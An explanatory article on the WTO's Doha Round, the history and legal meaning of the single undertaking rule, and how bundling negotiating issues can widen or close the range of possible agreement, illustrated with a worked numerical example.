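# The collapse of the WTO's Doha Round and the single undertaking rule

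## The WTO, its trade rounds and the aims of the Doha Round

The Doha Round was a trade negotiation among all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva-based body that administers the rules of international trade. Trade ministers launched it in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001 and meant to finish by 1 January 2005. The negotiation followed the single undertaking rule, under which members negotiate, conclude and bring into force all parts of a deal as one package, and nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. The talks broke down in Geneva in July 2008 over an emergency tariff on farm imports. Members never formally closed the round, but they later gave up on finishing it as a single package.

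### What the WTO does

The WTO opened on 1 January 1995 and took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that had governed trade in goods since 1948. Its members, now 166, use it to negotiate trade agreements, settle disputes about those agreements and monitor each other's trade policies. The WTO's handbook *Understanding the WTO* (2003) describes the agreements as essentially contracts that oblige governments to keep their trade policies within limits they have accepted. The highest authority is the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of all the members' trade ministers at least once every two years. Members make decisions themselves, whereas at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund a board of directors decides on their behalf.

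The first article of the GATT sets out most-favoured-nation treatment, which despite its name means equal treatment. A government that lowers a duty for one member must lower it for all of them. If Japan cuts its tariff on Brazilian beef from 40% to 30%, it must also charge 30% on Australian and American beef. The main exceptions are free trade areas and special low duties on goods from developing countries. Even so, about 74% of world trade still moves on most-favoured-nation terms. *Bound tariff vs applied tariffs in developed vs developing countries* (Trade Treasury Payments, 2025) takes this figure from a joint WTO and UN survey.

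This makes bargaining awkward, because Japan's concession to Brazil also benefits every other country that sells beef, even if those countries offer nothing in return. Governments therefore rely on reciprocity. They expect a concession in return for each one they make, and they want the other large beneficiaries to make concessions too. Trade negotiators treat each cut in their own tariffs as a sacrifice, although most economists would say that a country gains from it. Lacey (2013) argues in *Life after Doha* that governments send negotiators to Geneva to get as much access to foreign markets as they can while giving away as little of their own as possible, and that the GATT succeeded because its design made use of that instinct.

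WTO members usually bargain over bound tariffs, the highest duties they have promised not to exceed. Applied tariffs are the duties they actually charge. The two tend to be the same in rich countries, but the gap can be very wide in developing countries. India's bound tariffs on farm goods average 113.1%, according to US government figures reported by the Deccan Chronicle. Its applied farm tariffs averaged 39% in 2023, according to WTO data in India Seatrade News. On those averages, India could cut its bound farm tariffs by a third, to about 75%, without lowering the duties it charges, though the gap is small or absent for some products. An American exporter would expect no new sales from such a cut, while an Indian minister would see a real loss of freedom to raise duties when world prices collapse, since a member that wants to exceed its bound rate must first negotiate with its trading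 partners and may have to compensate them. These figures are recent, but the same mismatch between what exporters would gain and what importing countries would give up ran through the Doha talks.

### Why governments negotiate in rounds

A round is a multi-year negotiation that covers many trade subjects at once. GATT members completed eight of them between 1947 and 1994. In the first, 23 countries dealt only with tariffs and exchanged 45,000 concessions, which affected about a fifth of world trade. By the eighth, the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, 123 countries were taking part, and the agenda had grown to include farm trade, textiles, services, intellectual property and the creation of the WTO. That round took seven and a half years, almost twice as long as planned.

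The argument for negotiating in packages is mostly political. A government may see the economic sense in opening its farm market but be unable to defend the decision at home. If the same deal benefits its manufacturers or banks, ministers can point to those gains when answering angry farmers. The WTO handbook, published two years into the Doha Round, credits such trade-offs with the farm reforms of the Uruguay Round and adds that weaker countries have more influence in a round than when they face a large economy alone. But it calls recent history "inconclusive" on whether packages or single subjects work better. After the Uruguay Round, members tried to negotiate on shipping by itself and failed, but in 1997 they concluded separate deals on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services.

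In a round, members first settle the modalities, the formulas and exceptions used to calculate each member's tariff and subsidy commitments, before they turn to individual products. A formula might cut the highest tariffs by the largest percentage, with an exception that lets each country shield a few sensitive products. Each member then applies the formula to its own list of tariffs and submits the result, called its schedule, for the others to check. Much of the remaining work is arithmetic and checking, so the hardest political fights come early. At Doha, ministers set a deadline of 31 March 2003 for settling the agriculture modalities. They missed it and were still arguing about the modalities in July 2008.

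### Consensus, voting and the Green Room

The WTO normally decides by consensus. Under a footnote to Article IX of its founding treaty, a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, which would need all 166 member governments to say yes. A member that stays away cannot block a decision, and one that attends but keeps quiet lets it through, even if it dislikes the text. Silence therefore counts as assent in consensus decisions, although Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki (2022), in *Silence in WTO*, point out that its legal meaning is often unclear in international law generally and in much of the WTO's committee work.

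Ehlermann and Ehring (2005) note in *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* that the GATT of 1947 provided only for votes and never used the word "consensus". Deciding by consensus became the practice over the following decades, and negotiators wrote it into the WTO's treaty in 1994. They kept voting as a fallback, with one vote per member. Ordinary decisions require a simple majority, admitting a new member requires two thirds, and a binding interpretation of an agreement requires three quarters.

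Members hardly ever use these powers. Wolfe and Ungphakorn (2025), in *On the Rocks*, count one vote in the organisation's history, on Ecuador's admission in 1995, and say it was a mistake because nobody opposed Ecuador. When members were deadlocked over the next director-general in 1999, some suggested a vote, but others refused for fear of setting a precedent for bigger questions. Members avoid voting mainly because a government would struggle to get its parliament to pass the laws needed to carry out a deal that other countries forced on it.

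Consensus decision-making lets any WTO member block almost any decision. Under the GATT, governments understood that they would do so only when a vital national interest was at stake. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, argues that members have stopped honouring this understanding. In one example, the United States refused to approve a meeting's agenda, which kept a complaint by Venezuela from being heard.

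Compromise is hard to reach with every member in the room, so much of the bargaining takes place in smaller groups. In a Green Room meeting, named after the director-general's conference room, about 30 invited delegations try to settle a text before all members see it. The full membership still has to accept the result by consensus. For decades the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada dominated these smaller groups, and poorer countries complained that others were making deals without them. Patel (2007), in *New Faces in the Green Room*, found that poorer countries had since gained more of a place by forming coalitions, whose coordinators could attend on behalf of dozens of governments. This raised the question of how far a coordinator could commit members who were not in the room.

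Consensus and the single undertaking are separate rules, and either can exist without the other. Consensus lets any member block a decision by objecting, while the single undertaking joins all the subjects of a negotiation into one package. GATT members already worked by consensus during the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, yet it ended in a set of separate agreements that most of them never signed. More recently, 126 members negotiated a stand-alone agreement on investment and asked in 2024 to add it to the WTO's rulebook, a step that requires consensus. India's objection was enough to block it, although the agreement was not part of a package. When a new member applies to join, by contrast, its terms of entry go to the membership as a single package, but a two-thirds majority can formally approve them. Both rules applied in the Doha Round, so a government with a grievance about cotton or rice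 could also hold up agreement on services and industrial tariffs.

### From Seattle to Doha

Ministers had first tried to launch a new round in Seattle in 1999, but failed amid large street protests. The protesters' role in the failure is disputed. According to Lacey, the mood in the city emboldened delegates from developing countries to let the plan fail.

Many developing countries were wary of a new round because they saw the Uruguay Round as a bargain in which they accepted new rules on services and intellectual property, and rich countries in return opened their markets for farm goods and textiles. Once the agreements were in force, they found that rich countries had kept most of their farm subsidies and could keep their textile quotas for another ten years. The grievance was widely felt, though Lacey concedes that it was not wholly fair, because the services agreement let developing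 countries opt out of a great deal and the poorest had extra time to apply the rules on intellectual property. Many developing countries wanted the WTO to fix the Uruguay Round agreements before it started negotiating new ones.

Two things changed the politics. Mike Moore, the WTO's director-general, concluded after Seattle that the organisation needed a new round soon and should present it as a round for development. The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed, two months before the Doha conference. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee on 20 September that a successful round would raise growth and also answer terrorism by reaffirming a commitment to open societies. Lacey, writing in 2013 after the round had broken down, thinks this reasoning was a mistake and that a round that starts and then fails can hurt the WTO as badly as having no round. In November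 2001, however, a second public failure to launch a round looked more dangerous than starting one that might fail.

India held out longest, objecting to negotiations on four subjects that the European Union and others had been pushing since a 1996 conference in Singapore: investment, competition policy, transparency in government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures). India gave way only when the text made talks on these "Singapore issues" depend on a further decision, by "explicit consensus", at the next ministerial conference.

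### The agenda and the promise of development

On 14 November 2001 the ministers adopted the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001), which set the agenda. They agreed to negotiate on:

- agriculture: lower barriers to imports, the reduction and eventual end of export subsidies, and substantial cuts in the domestic subsidies that distort trade
- tariffs and other barriers on industrial goods, which negotiators call non-agricultural market access, or NAMA
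- services
- intellectual property, chiefly an international register of protected names for wines and spirits
- the rules on anti-dumping duties, on subsidies (including those for fishing) and on regional trade agreements
- links between trade rules and environmental treaties, and barriers to trade in environmental goods and services
- the WTO's procedure for settling disputes, the one item that paragraph 47 of the declaration left outside the single undertaking
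- developing countries' difficulties in carrying out the Uruguay Round agreements.

Electronic commerce, the trade problems of small economies, debt and the transfer of technology were subjects for study only.

The round's official name was the Doha Development Agenda. In the declaration, ministers wrote that they would "seek to place" the needs and interests of developing countries at the heart of the work. In practice, this meant asking less of poorer members. The talks on industrial tariffs would require "less than full reciprocity" from developing countries, so they could make smaller cuts than rich countries. Every element of the agriculture deal was to include special treatment for them, with food security and rural development as accepted grounds for it. Ministers also adopted the aim of admitting goods from the least-developed countries free of duties and quotas.

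Lacey counted 63 uses of "developing" and "development" in ten pages and saw this as a bad sign, because so many of the sentences around those words commit nobody to anything. That criticism is fair for the opening paragraphs, but it understates the value of the passages on tariffs and farming, which developing countries could cite whenever others asked them for deeper cuts. The problem was that ministers never said how much less than full reciprocity would be enough, or which developing countries should benefit, so China and Brazil could claim the same label as Malawi.

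### The main players

Most governments wanted several things at once, and the following gives only the main one or two for each.

- The United States wanted larger markets for its farm goods, manufactures and services, above all in the big developing economies, as the return for cutting its farm subsidies.
- The European Union wanted access for its industrial goods and services, and at first the Singapore issues, while limiting how far it had to open its own farm market.
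- Brazil, a highly competitive farm exporter, wanted rich countries to cut their farm subsidies and tariffs.
- India wanted to protect its many small farmers from import surges and falling prices, and to keep the Singapore issues out.
- China, whose entry the Doha conference approved, had just made extensive commitments to open its market and wanted other members to take them into account before asking for more.
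- The G20, a coalition of developing countries that formed in 2003 under Brazil and India (and no relation to the later summits of heads of government), fought farm subsidies in rich countries. On tariffs it proposed a middle way between a formula that cuts the highest rates hardest and the looser method of the Uruguay Round, as Chomthongdi (2005), in *The “G-Guide” Groupings in the WTO Agriculture Negotiations*, explains.
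- The G33, also from 2003, with Indonesia as coordinator and India as a leading member, sought exemptions from tariff cuts for certain crops, and a special safeguard mechanism: a right for developing countries to raise farm tariffs temporarily when imports surge or prices fall.
- The African Group wanted special treatment for poor economies and an end to the American cotton subsidies that hurt West African growers. Many of its members also feared that general tariff cuts would wipe out the advantage they had from special low duties in Europe.

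India, China and Indonesia belonged to both the G20, alongside Brazil, which wanted to sell more food abroad, and the G33, which aimed to keep some food imports out. The coalitions stayed united as long as the argument was about American and European subsidies. On 20 July 2008, on the eve of the Geneva meeting, they still issued a *Developing-country groups joint statement* (2008) calling on developed countries to show leadership from the outset.

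### Main events, 2001 to 2015

- November 2001: ministers launch the round in Doha.
- September 2003: the ministerial conference in Cancún collapses.
- July 2004: members agree on a framework for the talks and keep only one of the Singapore issues, trade facilitation.
- December 2005: in Hong Kong, ministers set 2013 as the end date for farm export subsidies.
- July 2006: talks in Geneva fail over farm subsidies and tariffs, and negotiations stop for some months.
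- July 2008: ministers meet in Geneva for nine days and fail to agree on the special safeguard mechanism.
- December 2013: in Bali, ministers conclude a separate agreement on trade facilitation.
- December 2015: in Nairobi, members fail to agree on whether the Doha mandate still stands.

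## The single undertaking: what the rule says and where it came from

Ministers set out the single undertaking in paragraph 47 of the WTO's Doha declaration. They agreed to treat "the conduct, conclusion and entry into force of the outcome" as parts of a single undertaking, except for reforms to the dispute settlement system. They allowed members to apply agreements reached early and promised to count those agreements when judging the overall balance of the final deal.

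The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* summarises the rule with the slogan that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. In *Single Undertaking*, a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Chandrakant Patel (2003) objects that the slogan is narrower than the ministers' paragraph on the single undertaking. The slogan covers only the outcome, but ministers also made promises about how they would negotiate and when the new rules would start.

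### Conduct, conclusion and entry into force

Negotiators chose the three terms carefully, according to Wolfe's *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* (2008). Wolfe interviewed more than 50 senior officials and ambassadors in Geneva during the round.

"Conduct" means that all the subjects move forward together. Wolfe counts four major negotiating groups at Doha (agriculture, industrial goods, services and trade rules) and three less central ones (trade facilitation, development and the environment), each with a chair who drafted texts. Working in parallel lets a government compare its gains in one group with its concessions in another. The European Union, for example, insisted on the same timetable for industrial tariffs and services as for agriculture, so that it could weigh gains in those areas against its concessions on farming. Small delegations struggle with this because they cannot staff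 seven groups at once. In 2002 the committee supervising the talks therefore asked that, as far as possible, only one group meet at a time.

The slogan describes the "conclusion" part of the rule. The package had about 20 subjects, according to the WTO's *The Doha Round texts and related documents* (2014). A finished text on any of them stayed provisional until the rest were finished and every member had accepted the whole package. Under paragraph 45, ministers would then hold a special session to adopt all the results. Until that session, a government could withdraw an offer on services because it disliked the latest draft on cotton.

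"Entry into force" means that the new rules would begin to bind all members at the same time. This protects a government that has cut its tariffs against the risk that an important trading partner never ratifies the deal. Each member has a different set of important partners, so ratification by a smaller group would not reassure everyone. Members had thought less about entry into force than about any other part of the rule. A round can produce new tariff commitments, ministerial decisions and treaty amendments, and each has its own legal procedure. Kennedy (2011) argues in *Two Single Undertakings* that treating the round as a single undertaking does not mean its results can be added to the existing treaties at the same time for every member.

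### The two exceptions

The Dispute Settlement Understanding is the treaty under which WTO panels hear complaints by one member against another. Ministers kept its reform out of the package and set a separate deadline of May 2003 for those talks. They thought a better system for settling disputes would benefit all members about equally, so nobody would need a concession on farm goods or services in exchange for it.

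The exception for early agreements is wider and much vaguer. Members can apply an early agreement provisionally or definitively. A provisional agreement is probably not binding and no member can bring a case under it. A definitive one most likely has full legal force and so is no longer part of the package. In December 2006, members chose to apply provisionally a procedure that made regional trade agreements more transparent. A 2003 decision on poor countries' access to medicines worked much like a definitive early agreement, though members did not cite paragraph 47 when they adopted it.

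The exception is hard to use because of the promise to count early agreements in the overall balance. To keep it, members would have to put a value on the early agreement and guess what the final deal would have looked like without it. They could not even agree on how to compare the subjects still under negotiation. In 2007 the chair of the industrial tariff talks reported, in a passage that Wolfe quotes, that members had no common method for measuring balance and that each insisted on judging it alone. Nobody could therefore calculate how much credit a government should get for giving something away early.

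An early agreement also uses up a bargaining chip. Once exporters have the simpler customs procedures they wanted, their governments have less reason to give way on farm subsidies. The European Community (EC), as the EU was then known in trade matters, understood this in the Uruguay Round. According to Patel, it reportedly told other governments that the only early harvest date that interested it was the round's closing date. Early agreements also needed consensus, so any member with the same worry could refuse. Kanth (2024) reports in *Trade* that the United States and the EU invoked the clause in 2011 to put trade facilitation first. This was its first big test, and it came only after the Doha Round had stalled.

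### The Tokyo Round and its codes

The idea of negotiating on several subjects at once goes back at least to the 1960s, but a phrase like "single undertaking" first appeared in the 1973 declaration that launched the Tokyo Round. In it, ministers described the negotiations as "one undertaking" whose elements would "move forward together". This was a promise about the pace of the talks and did not oblige anyone to accept the results. Wolfe concludes that it had no bearing on how the round ended.

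The Tokyo Round ended in 1979 with nine separate agreements, and governments could choose which to join. Six were codes on subsidies, anti-dumping duties, customs valuation, import licensing, product standards and government procurement. The other three covered civil aircraft, dairy products and beef. Some countries, mainly rich ones, joined all the codes, while others joined one or two and many joined none.

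Patel gives developing countries' reasons for staying out of the codes. The major trading countries had negotiated the codes largely among themselves and offered them to everyone else as finished texts. The subsidies code covered in detail how to investigate subsidised imports but did little to restrain the subsidies themselves, especially in farming. The round had also left in place rich countries' quotas on textiles and clothing, which mattered more to many poor exporters than anything in the codes.

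American officials and many trade scholars, however, complained of free riding by countries that took on few obligations but still received most-favoured-nation treatment. They also complained that the rules were fragmented. Each code had a different membership, so two GATT members might share rules on dumping but not on subsidies, and traders had to know which governments had signed which codes.

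The extent of free riding is open to doubt. Patel cites an older calculation that, in the two rounds before Tokyo, countries that had made concessions in return supplied up to 90% of American imports of the goods on which the United States cut tariffs. Negotiators had chosen the products so that outsiders gained little. This is good evidence about tariffs but weaker evidence about codes, because a government can pick products that its bargaining partners export, but it is harder to write a customs procedure that helps only some of the importers who use it. The fragmentation is beyond dispute, although a country that thought the codes useless or unfair had no reason to regret it.

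### The compromise at Punta del Este

The term "single undertaking" first appeared in a GATT declaration in September 1986, when ministers launched the Uruguay Round at Punta del Este in Uruguay. They applied it to "the launching, the conduct and the implementation of the outcome". This went well beyond the Tokyo Declaration, since it covered the results of the negotiations as well as their pace. The drafters at Doha later copied the Punta del Este declaration's clause on early agreements almost word for word.

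But its scope was much smaller than at Doha. The United States wanted the new round to cover services, while a group of ten developing countries led by Brazil and India opposed any GATT negotiation on services. The EC, Brazil and India worked out a compromise that split the declaration into one part on goods and another on services. The single undertaking appeared only in the part on goods.

India put its interpretation on record early in the talks. It understood that the negotiations on goods and services would start and finish together under one supervising committee, and that ministers would decide at the end how to carry out the results. India accepted no other link between the two. It did not assume that every result would bind every country, or expect anyone to trade concessions on goods for concessions on services. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World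 Conform*, noted that the EC had not challenged this statement.

### How the Uruguay Round closed

By 1990 many developing countries had kept quiet or stayed away while others negotiated on intellectual property, investment and services. They were planning to do what they had done in 1979. Raghavan reported in October 1990 that some of their diplomats had said privately that their governments would not sign the results.

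Under GATT law, a country could turn down every new agreement and still sell to the United States and Europe on the old terms. An amendment to the GATT bound only the countries that accepted it, and any change to the article on most-favoured-nation treatment needed unanimous consent.

In the same month, the United States and the EC circulated informal papers on how to close this way out. The United States proposed replacing the GATT with a new treaty. The EC thought that too complicated to arrange in time, and suggested putting most of the results into a single protocol that countries would have to accept in full or not at all. If too few countries accepted, the EC wrote, the idea of leaving the GATT and concluding a new one could be "used as a leverage".

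Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, describes what followed. Steinberg had worked as a lawyer in the office of the US Trade Representative, and says that in 1991 the two sides settled on a plan that they themselves called "the power play". It had four steps:

1. The United States and the EC would withdraw from the original GATT of 1947, which would end their promise of most-favoured-nation treatment under it.
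2. They would join a new treaty, the GATT 1994, with the same substance but a separate legal existence.
3. They would owe most-favoured-nation treatment under the new treaty only to countries that had accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements.
4. Any country that refused would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

Under the old arrangements, a country that exported shirts could decline to sign an agreement on intellectual property without losing anything. Once the single undertaking applied, the United States and the European Community could charge any duty they liked on that country's shirts if it refused to sign.

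On 20 December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the GATT's director-general, issued a draft of the whole agreement and stated that no part of it was agreed until the whole package was. From then on, anyone who wanted a change needed a consensus to reopen the draft. The consensus requirement, which normally lets a dissatisfied government block a text, now made it harder for such a government to change one. Patel writes that the only changes made over the next two years were those the major industrial countries had agreed on, while developing countries looked on.

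Ministers signed the results at Marrakesh in April 1994. A government could accept the WTO Agreement only as a whole and without reservations. That November the United States announced that it would give 60 days' notice and leave both the old GATT and the Tokyo codes once Congress had approved the new treaty. *US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947* (Raghavan, 1994) described the United States as alone in this position in the committee preparing the WTO, where others were looking for ways to manage a transition. In December GATT members decided to let the old and new treaties exist side by side for a time.

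Developing countries got something for their signatures, including new limits on what rich countries could do in textiles and tropical products, so the outcome was not purely coerced. Wolfe treats it as an exchange in which each government finally judged the offer good enough. But that judgment depended on the alternative to signing, which the two largest traders had just made much worse. The Uruguay Round fits a pattern that Steinberg (2002) found in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, an earlier study of GATT and WTO bargaining, in which governments launch rounds by following the rules of consensus fairly faithfully and the most powerful close them by using their power.

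### Who wanted the rule, and why

Scholars and negotiators disagree about where the single undertaking came from, partly because they have different years in mind.

According to Patel, the EC took the initiative on the single undertaking in 1986. Many delegations thought its real aim was to protect its farm policy. If everything had to move together, the EC could hold back on agriculture until others made concessions in return, and refuse a deal if they did not. These suspicions are weak evidence of its motive, but the EC later acted this way, demanding parallel progress in 1987 while the United States sought an early deal on farm trade. Several Latin American farm exporters supported the same wording for the opposite reason. The United States and the EC had kept agriculture out of the Tokyo Round bargain, and a package would make that harder to do again. These exporters used the rule to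 their advantage in December 1990, when they refused at a ministerial meeting in Brussels to accept deals in other areas without satisfactory progress on farming.

Wolfe reports another account, in which negotiators put the rule into the 1986 declaration to get around Brazil and India's demand to keep services separate. This is hard to reconcile with the declaration's text, which applied the rule only to goods. More likely, the United States wanted to link goods and services before the conference, as Raghavan reported, and gave up the link to get the round started.

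The accounts of 1990 and 1991 concern a different problem, how to finish the negotiations. According to one, American negotiators wanted to avoid another set of optional codes. Congress had voted on the Tokyo results as a single package, under a law that did not let it choose among the parts, and US officials wanted other governments to face the same choice. According to the other, the pressure came from the plan for a common dispute settlement system. If one set of panels was to hear complaints about goods, services and patents, it made sense for every country to have accepted the rules on all of them. The two accounts can both be true, and they help to explain how a promise about goods, with no presumption that everyone would accept every result, became within five years a demand to accept everything.

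Developing countries accepted the rule again at Doha despite that experience. Julio Lacarte Muró, a Uruguayan diplomat who had chaired one of the Uruguay Round's negotiating groups, argued for it in 1999 on the grounds that a poor country could offset a concession on one subject with a gain on another. The head of the UN's trade and development agency was more guarded, and warned that one side could again end up with 90% of the benefits. At Doha, many developing countries and the EU each saw the rule as protection against the other. The developing countries wanted their complaints about the Uruguay Round agreements inside the package, where others could not ignore them, while the EU wanted to be sure of getting concessions in return for opening its farm market.

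### A way of negotiating and a set of treaties

Since the Uruguay Round, the term "single undertaking" has had two meanings, which people often confuse. It can mean the method of negotiating described in paragraph 47, or the unified body of treaties that came into force in 1995, which a country must accept whole to be a member.

Article II of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* makes the main annexed agreements binding on all members. The exceptions are a few plurilateral agreements, which create rights and obligations only for the members that have accepted them. According to Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, all but two of more than thirty agreements bound all 148 members by 2005. But two governments that accept the same text can have quite different obligations under it, because of longer deadlines, exemptions and special treatment for developing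 countries.

The negotiating method has a weaker legal basis. Ministers promised in a declaration to use it for one round, and they could drop it by consensus without amending the treaties. Patel concludes that it is neither a binding norm nor a basic principle of the trading system. Wolfe gives it far more weight because negotiators from both rich and poor countries treated it as beyond debate. Patel has the better legal case, since members negotiated the single-subject deals of the late 1990s without the method while the existing agreements continued to bind them all.

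### Why nobody could repeat the threat at Doha

Members revived the single undertaking at Doha, but without the threat that had been used to close the Uruguay Round. In 1994, a government that refused the package stood to lose the rights it already had. If ministers had put a finished Doha package to a decision in 2008, a government could have rejected it and kept all its rights under the 1994 treaties. To recreate the threat, the United States and the EU would have had to leave the WTO and found another organisation, giving up the dispute settlement system and the agreements on services and intellectual property that they had worked hard to obtain.

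Steinberg also describes a legal obstacle that the United States and the EC had created for themselves. By 2009 the EC had free trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had agreements with 15, which accounted for nearly a third of its trade. Each agreement contained a promise of most-favoured-nation treatment. If the United States or the EC had left the WTO, its partners could have relied on these agreements to keep their market access.

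This explanation is convincing for Mexico or Chile but less so for the countries that mattered most in 2008. India, China and Brazil had no free trade agreement with either the United States or the EU. The size of their own markets protected them more, because American and European exporters wanted to enter those markets and could not risk losing them to retaliation. The power play had also needed Washington and Brussels to act together, and by the Doha Round they wanted different things. Diplomats had long called the four powers that dominated the small meetings "the Quad". Steinberg notes that in Doha-era Geneva the name had come to mean a group in which Brazil and India replaced Japan and Canada.

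## How bundling issues can make a deal possible or block it

Nobody in the Doha Round could repeat the threat that had closed the Uruguay Round, so a deal required every government to judge the package better than no agreement. Issue linkage, which makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another, can help governments find such a package or prevent them from finding one.

Governments link issues mainly to gain leverage or to benefit both sides. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the well-known cases governments seemed to be using their strength on one issue to get their way on others. President Nixon, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. Linkage can also benefit both sides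 when two governments have different priorities. Each can give way on the issue that matters less to it, and they can reach agreements that would fail if negotiated separately.

A government's alternative to a deal is the best it can do if the talks fail. In a trade round, this usually means keeping the existing rules, perhaps along with some separate free trade agreements. The range of possible agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to its alternative. Sebenius (1983) argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding or removing an issue can create, widen, shrink or destroy this range.

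### A worked example

Suppose Exporter X and Importer Y are negotiating over farm and industrial tariffs. Each side scores a result by how much it gains or loses, including any political damage at home, and no deal scores zero. X gains 5 from farm cuts and loses 2 on industrial tariffs. Y gains 4 on industrial tariffs and loses 6 on farm cuts.

They can also agree on a safeguard that lets Y raise its farm tariffs again in an emergency. Its strength, s, runs from 0 (no safeguard) to 1 (the strongest on offer). The safeguard returns 3s to Y and takes 4s from X.

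Neither issue can pass on its own. X vetoes the industrial cuts because it only loses from them, and Y vetoes the farm cuts because even the strongest safeguard makes up for only half of Y's losses.

If they bundle the two issues, X gets 5 − 2 − 4s, or 3 − 4s, and can accept any s up to 3/4. Y gets 4 − 6 + 3s, or 3s − 2, and needs s to be at least 2/3. A deal is therefore possible only if s is between 2/3 and 3/4. At s = 0.7, X gains 0.2 and Y gains 0.1.

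The gains are small because Y gets X's industrial cuts in return for farm cuts that hurt Y more than they help X. The safeguard also reduces the total gain, since X loses 4 for every 3 that Y gets. If Y could pay in cash, they could leave farming alone, cut industrial tariffs, and have Y pay X something between 2 and 4. They would then share a total gain of 2 instead of 0.3. But governments rarely pay each other in this way. *Smaller Exchanges, Larger Regimes* (Chung 2010) reports that they tend to see such payments as too openly redistributive, and that when they do pay, they usually attach a purpose, such as a fund for environmental protection in poorer countries. Adding issues gives governments other ways to compensate each other.

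If the deal also includes a services agreement worth 1 to each side, X gets 4 − 4s and Y gets 3s − 1. X can then accept even the strongest safeguard, s = 1, and Y needs s to be at least 1/3, so both sides can now accept any s from 1/3 to 1.

This works only if X and Y hold back the services agreement until they settle the rest. Both would happily sign it on its own, but then neither would lose it by walking away from the farm talks, and the range for the remaining issues would shrink back to between 2/3 and 3/4. Tying services to farming widens the range by giving X and Y more to lose, but if the talks fail anyway, they also lose a services agreement that neither opposed.

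An extra issue can also narrow the range of acceptable deals or eliminate it. Suppose a third member insists on a new rule that reduces X's gain by 2 and gives Y nothing. If the rule joins the original bundle, without services, X gets 1 − 4s and can accept s only up to 1/4. Y still needs at least 2/3, so no value of s is acceptable to both. With services in the package, the range narrows to between 1/3 and 1/2, and a second rule of the same kind would eliminate it.

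| Package | X gets | Y gets | Values of s that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm cuts and safeguard | 5 − 4s | 3s − 6 | none |
| Industrial tariffs | −2 | 4 | none |
| Farm cuts, safeguard and industrial tariffs (the original bundle) | 3 − 4s | 3s − 2 | 2/3 to 3/4 |
| Original bundle plus services | 4 − 4s | 3s − 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Original bundle plus the costly rule | 1 − 4s | 3s − 2 | none |
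| Original bundle plus services and the costly rule | 2 − 4s | 3s − 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |

More generally, an issue worth a to X and b to Y raises the highest s that X can accept by a/4 and lowers the lowest s that Y can accept by b/3, so it makes agreement easier whenever 3a + 4b is above zero. An issue that takes 1 from X and gives 1 to Y meets this condition, although it creates no value overall, because X loses less than it would by giving Y the same gain through a stronger safeguard.

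Davis (2004) argues in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* that bundling can also change how governments value a deal, because it gives more groups a stake in it. Wolfe gives the example of business associations in Europe and Japan, which lobbied for the whole Uruguay Round package, including farm reforms, once it covered services and intellectual property.

### Allowing a bundle and requiring one

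Countries X and Y would choose to bundle farm and industrial tariffs even if no rule required it. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish between letting governments trade one issue against another and forbidding them to settle any issue separately. The single undertaking is an example of the second, which they call a tie-in.

Conconi and Perroni model three identical countries that negotiate over trade and cross-border pollution. A tie-in, which requires countries to cooperate on both issues or on neither, can help by stopping a country from joining the trade agreement while leaving the others to cut pollution. But it can also break up a global deal that would otherwise hold. Without a tie-in, if country A left the deal, B and C could respond by forming a trade bloc and dropping the expensive pollution cuts. If that would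 leave A worse off than the global deal, A stays. With a tie-in, B and C can't form the trade bloc without also cutting pollution. If they cooperate on both, A can leave and still benefit from their pollution cuts.

The Doha rule was stricter, because it did not let B and C go ahead with a smaller package of their own. Conconi and Perroni note that under such a strict rule their three countries would always reach the global deal, since the only alternative would be no cooperation. That result depends on the countries being identical, but WTO members had very different interests, and many could sign free trade agreements elsewhere. The model is good evidence that a compulsory bundle can backfire, but we cannot use it to determine whether the Doha bundle did.

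### Why many vetoes make agreement harder

Under consensus, X and Y also need every other member not to object. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a "veto player" as any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players rises and as their preferences move further apart. Tsebelis's example is the European Union, where in practice each government had a veto over new laws until a treaty signed in the 1980s introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

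The WTO had 151 members in 2008. Wolfe estimates that it had two or three times as many veto players, because a parliament or a powerful ministry can also stop a government from agreeing.

Many of these vetoes make no difference because, as Tsebelis shows, a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no further obstacle. If a second importer needs a safeguard of at least 1/2, X and Y can ignore this demand because Y already insists on 2/3. But a second exporter that cannot accept more than 0.6 would block the original deal, even though X and Y could agree between themselves.

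When the only question is how strong the safeguard should be, negotiators only have to satisfy the most demanding importer and the most demanding exporter. With 20 subjects, far more governments are likely to hold an extreme position on at least one of them. A country might be moderate on farm tariffs and services but unable to accept the text on cotton. A larger package gives negotiators more ways to win each government's support, but it also increases the number of governments they have to satisfy.

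### Why talks can fail when a deal exists

X and Y know each other's scores, but real governments hide theirs. If Y could hide its scores, it would have a reason to exaggerate its farm losses, because X might then offer a stronger safeguard. But if Y claimed a loss of 6.3 instead of 6, an exaggeration of 5%, it would seem to need an s of about 0.77, which is more than X can accept. The original deal would then look impossible, and X could not easily tell whether Y was bluffing. With services in the package, the same exaggeration would still leave plenty of room for a deal, because Y would seem to need an s of only 0.43 and X could accept up to 1.

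Some governments do not know their own limits either. Wolfe found that even the largest and most sophisticated developing-country delegations admitted that they did not really know their alternative to a deal.

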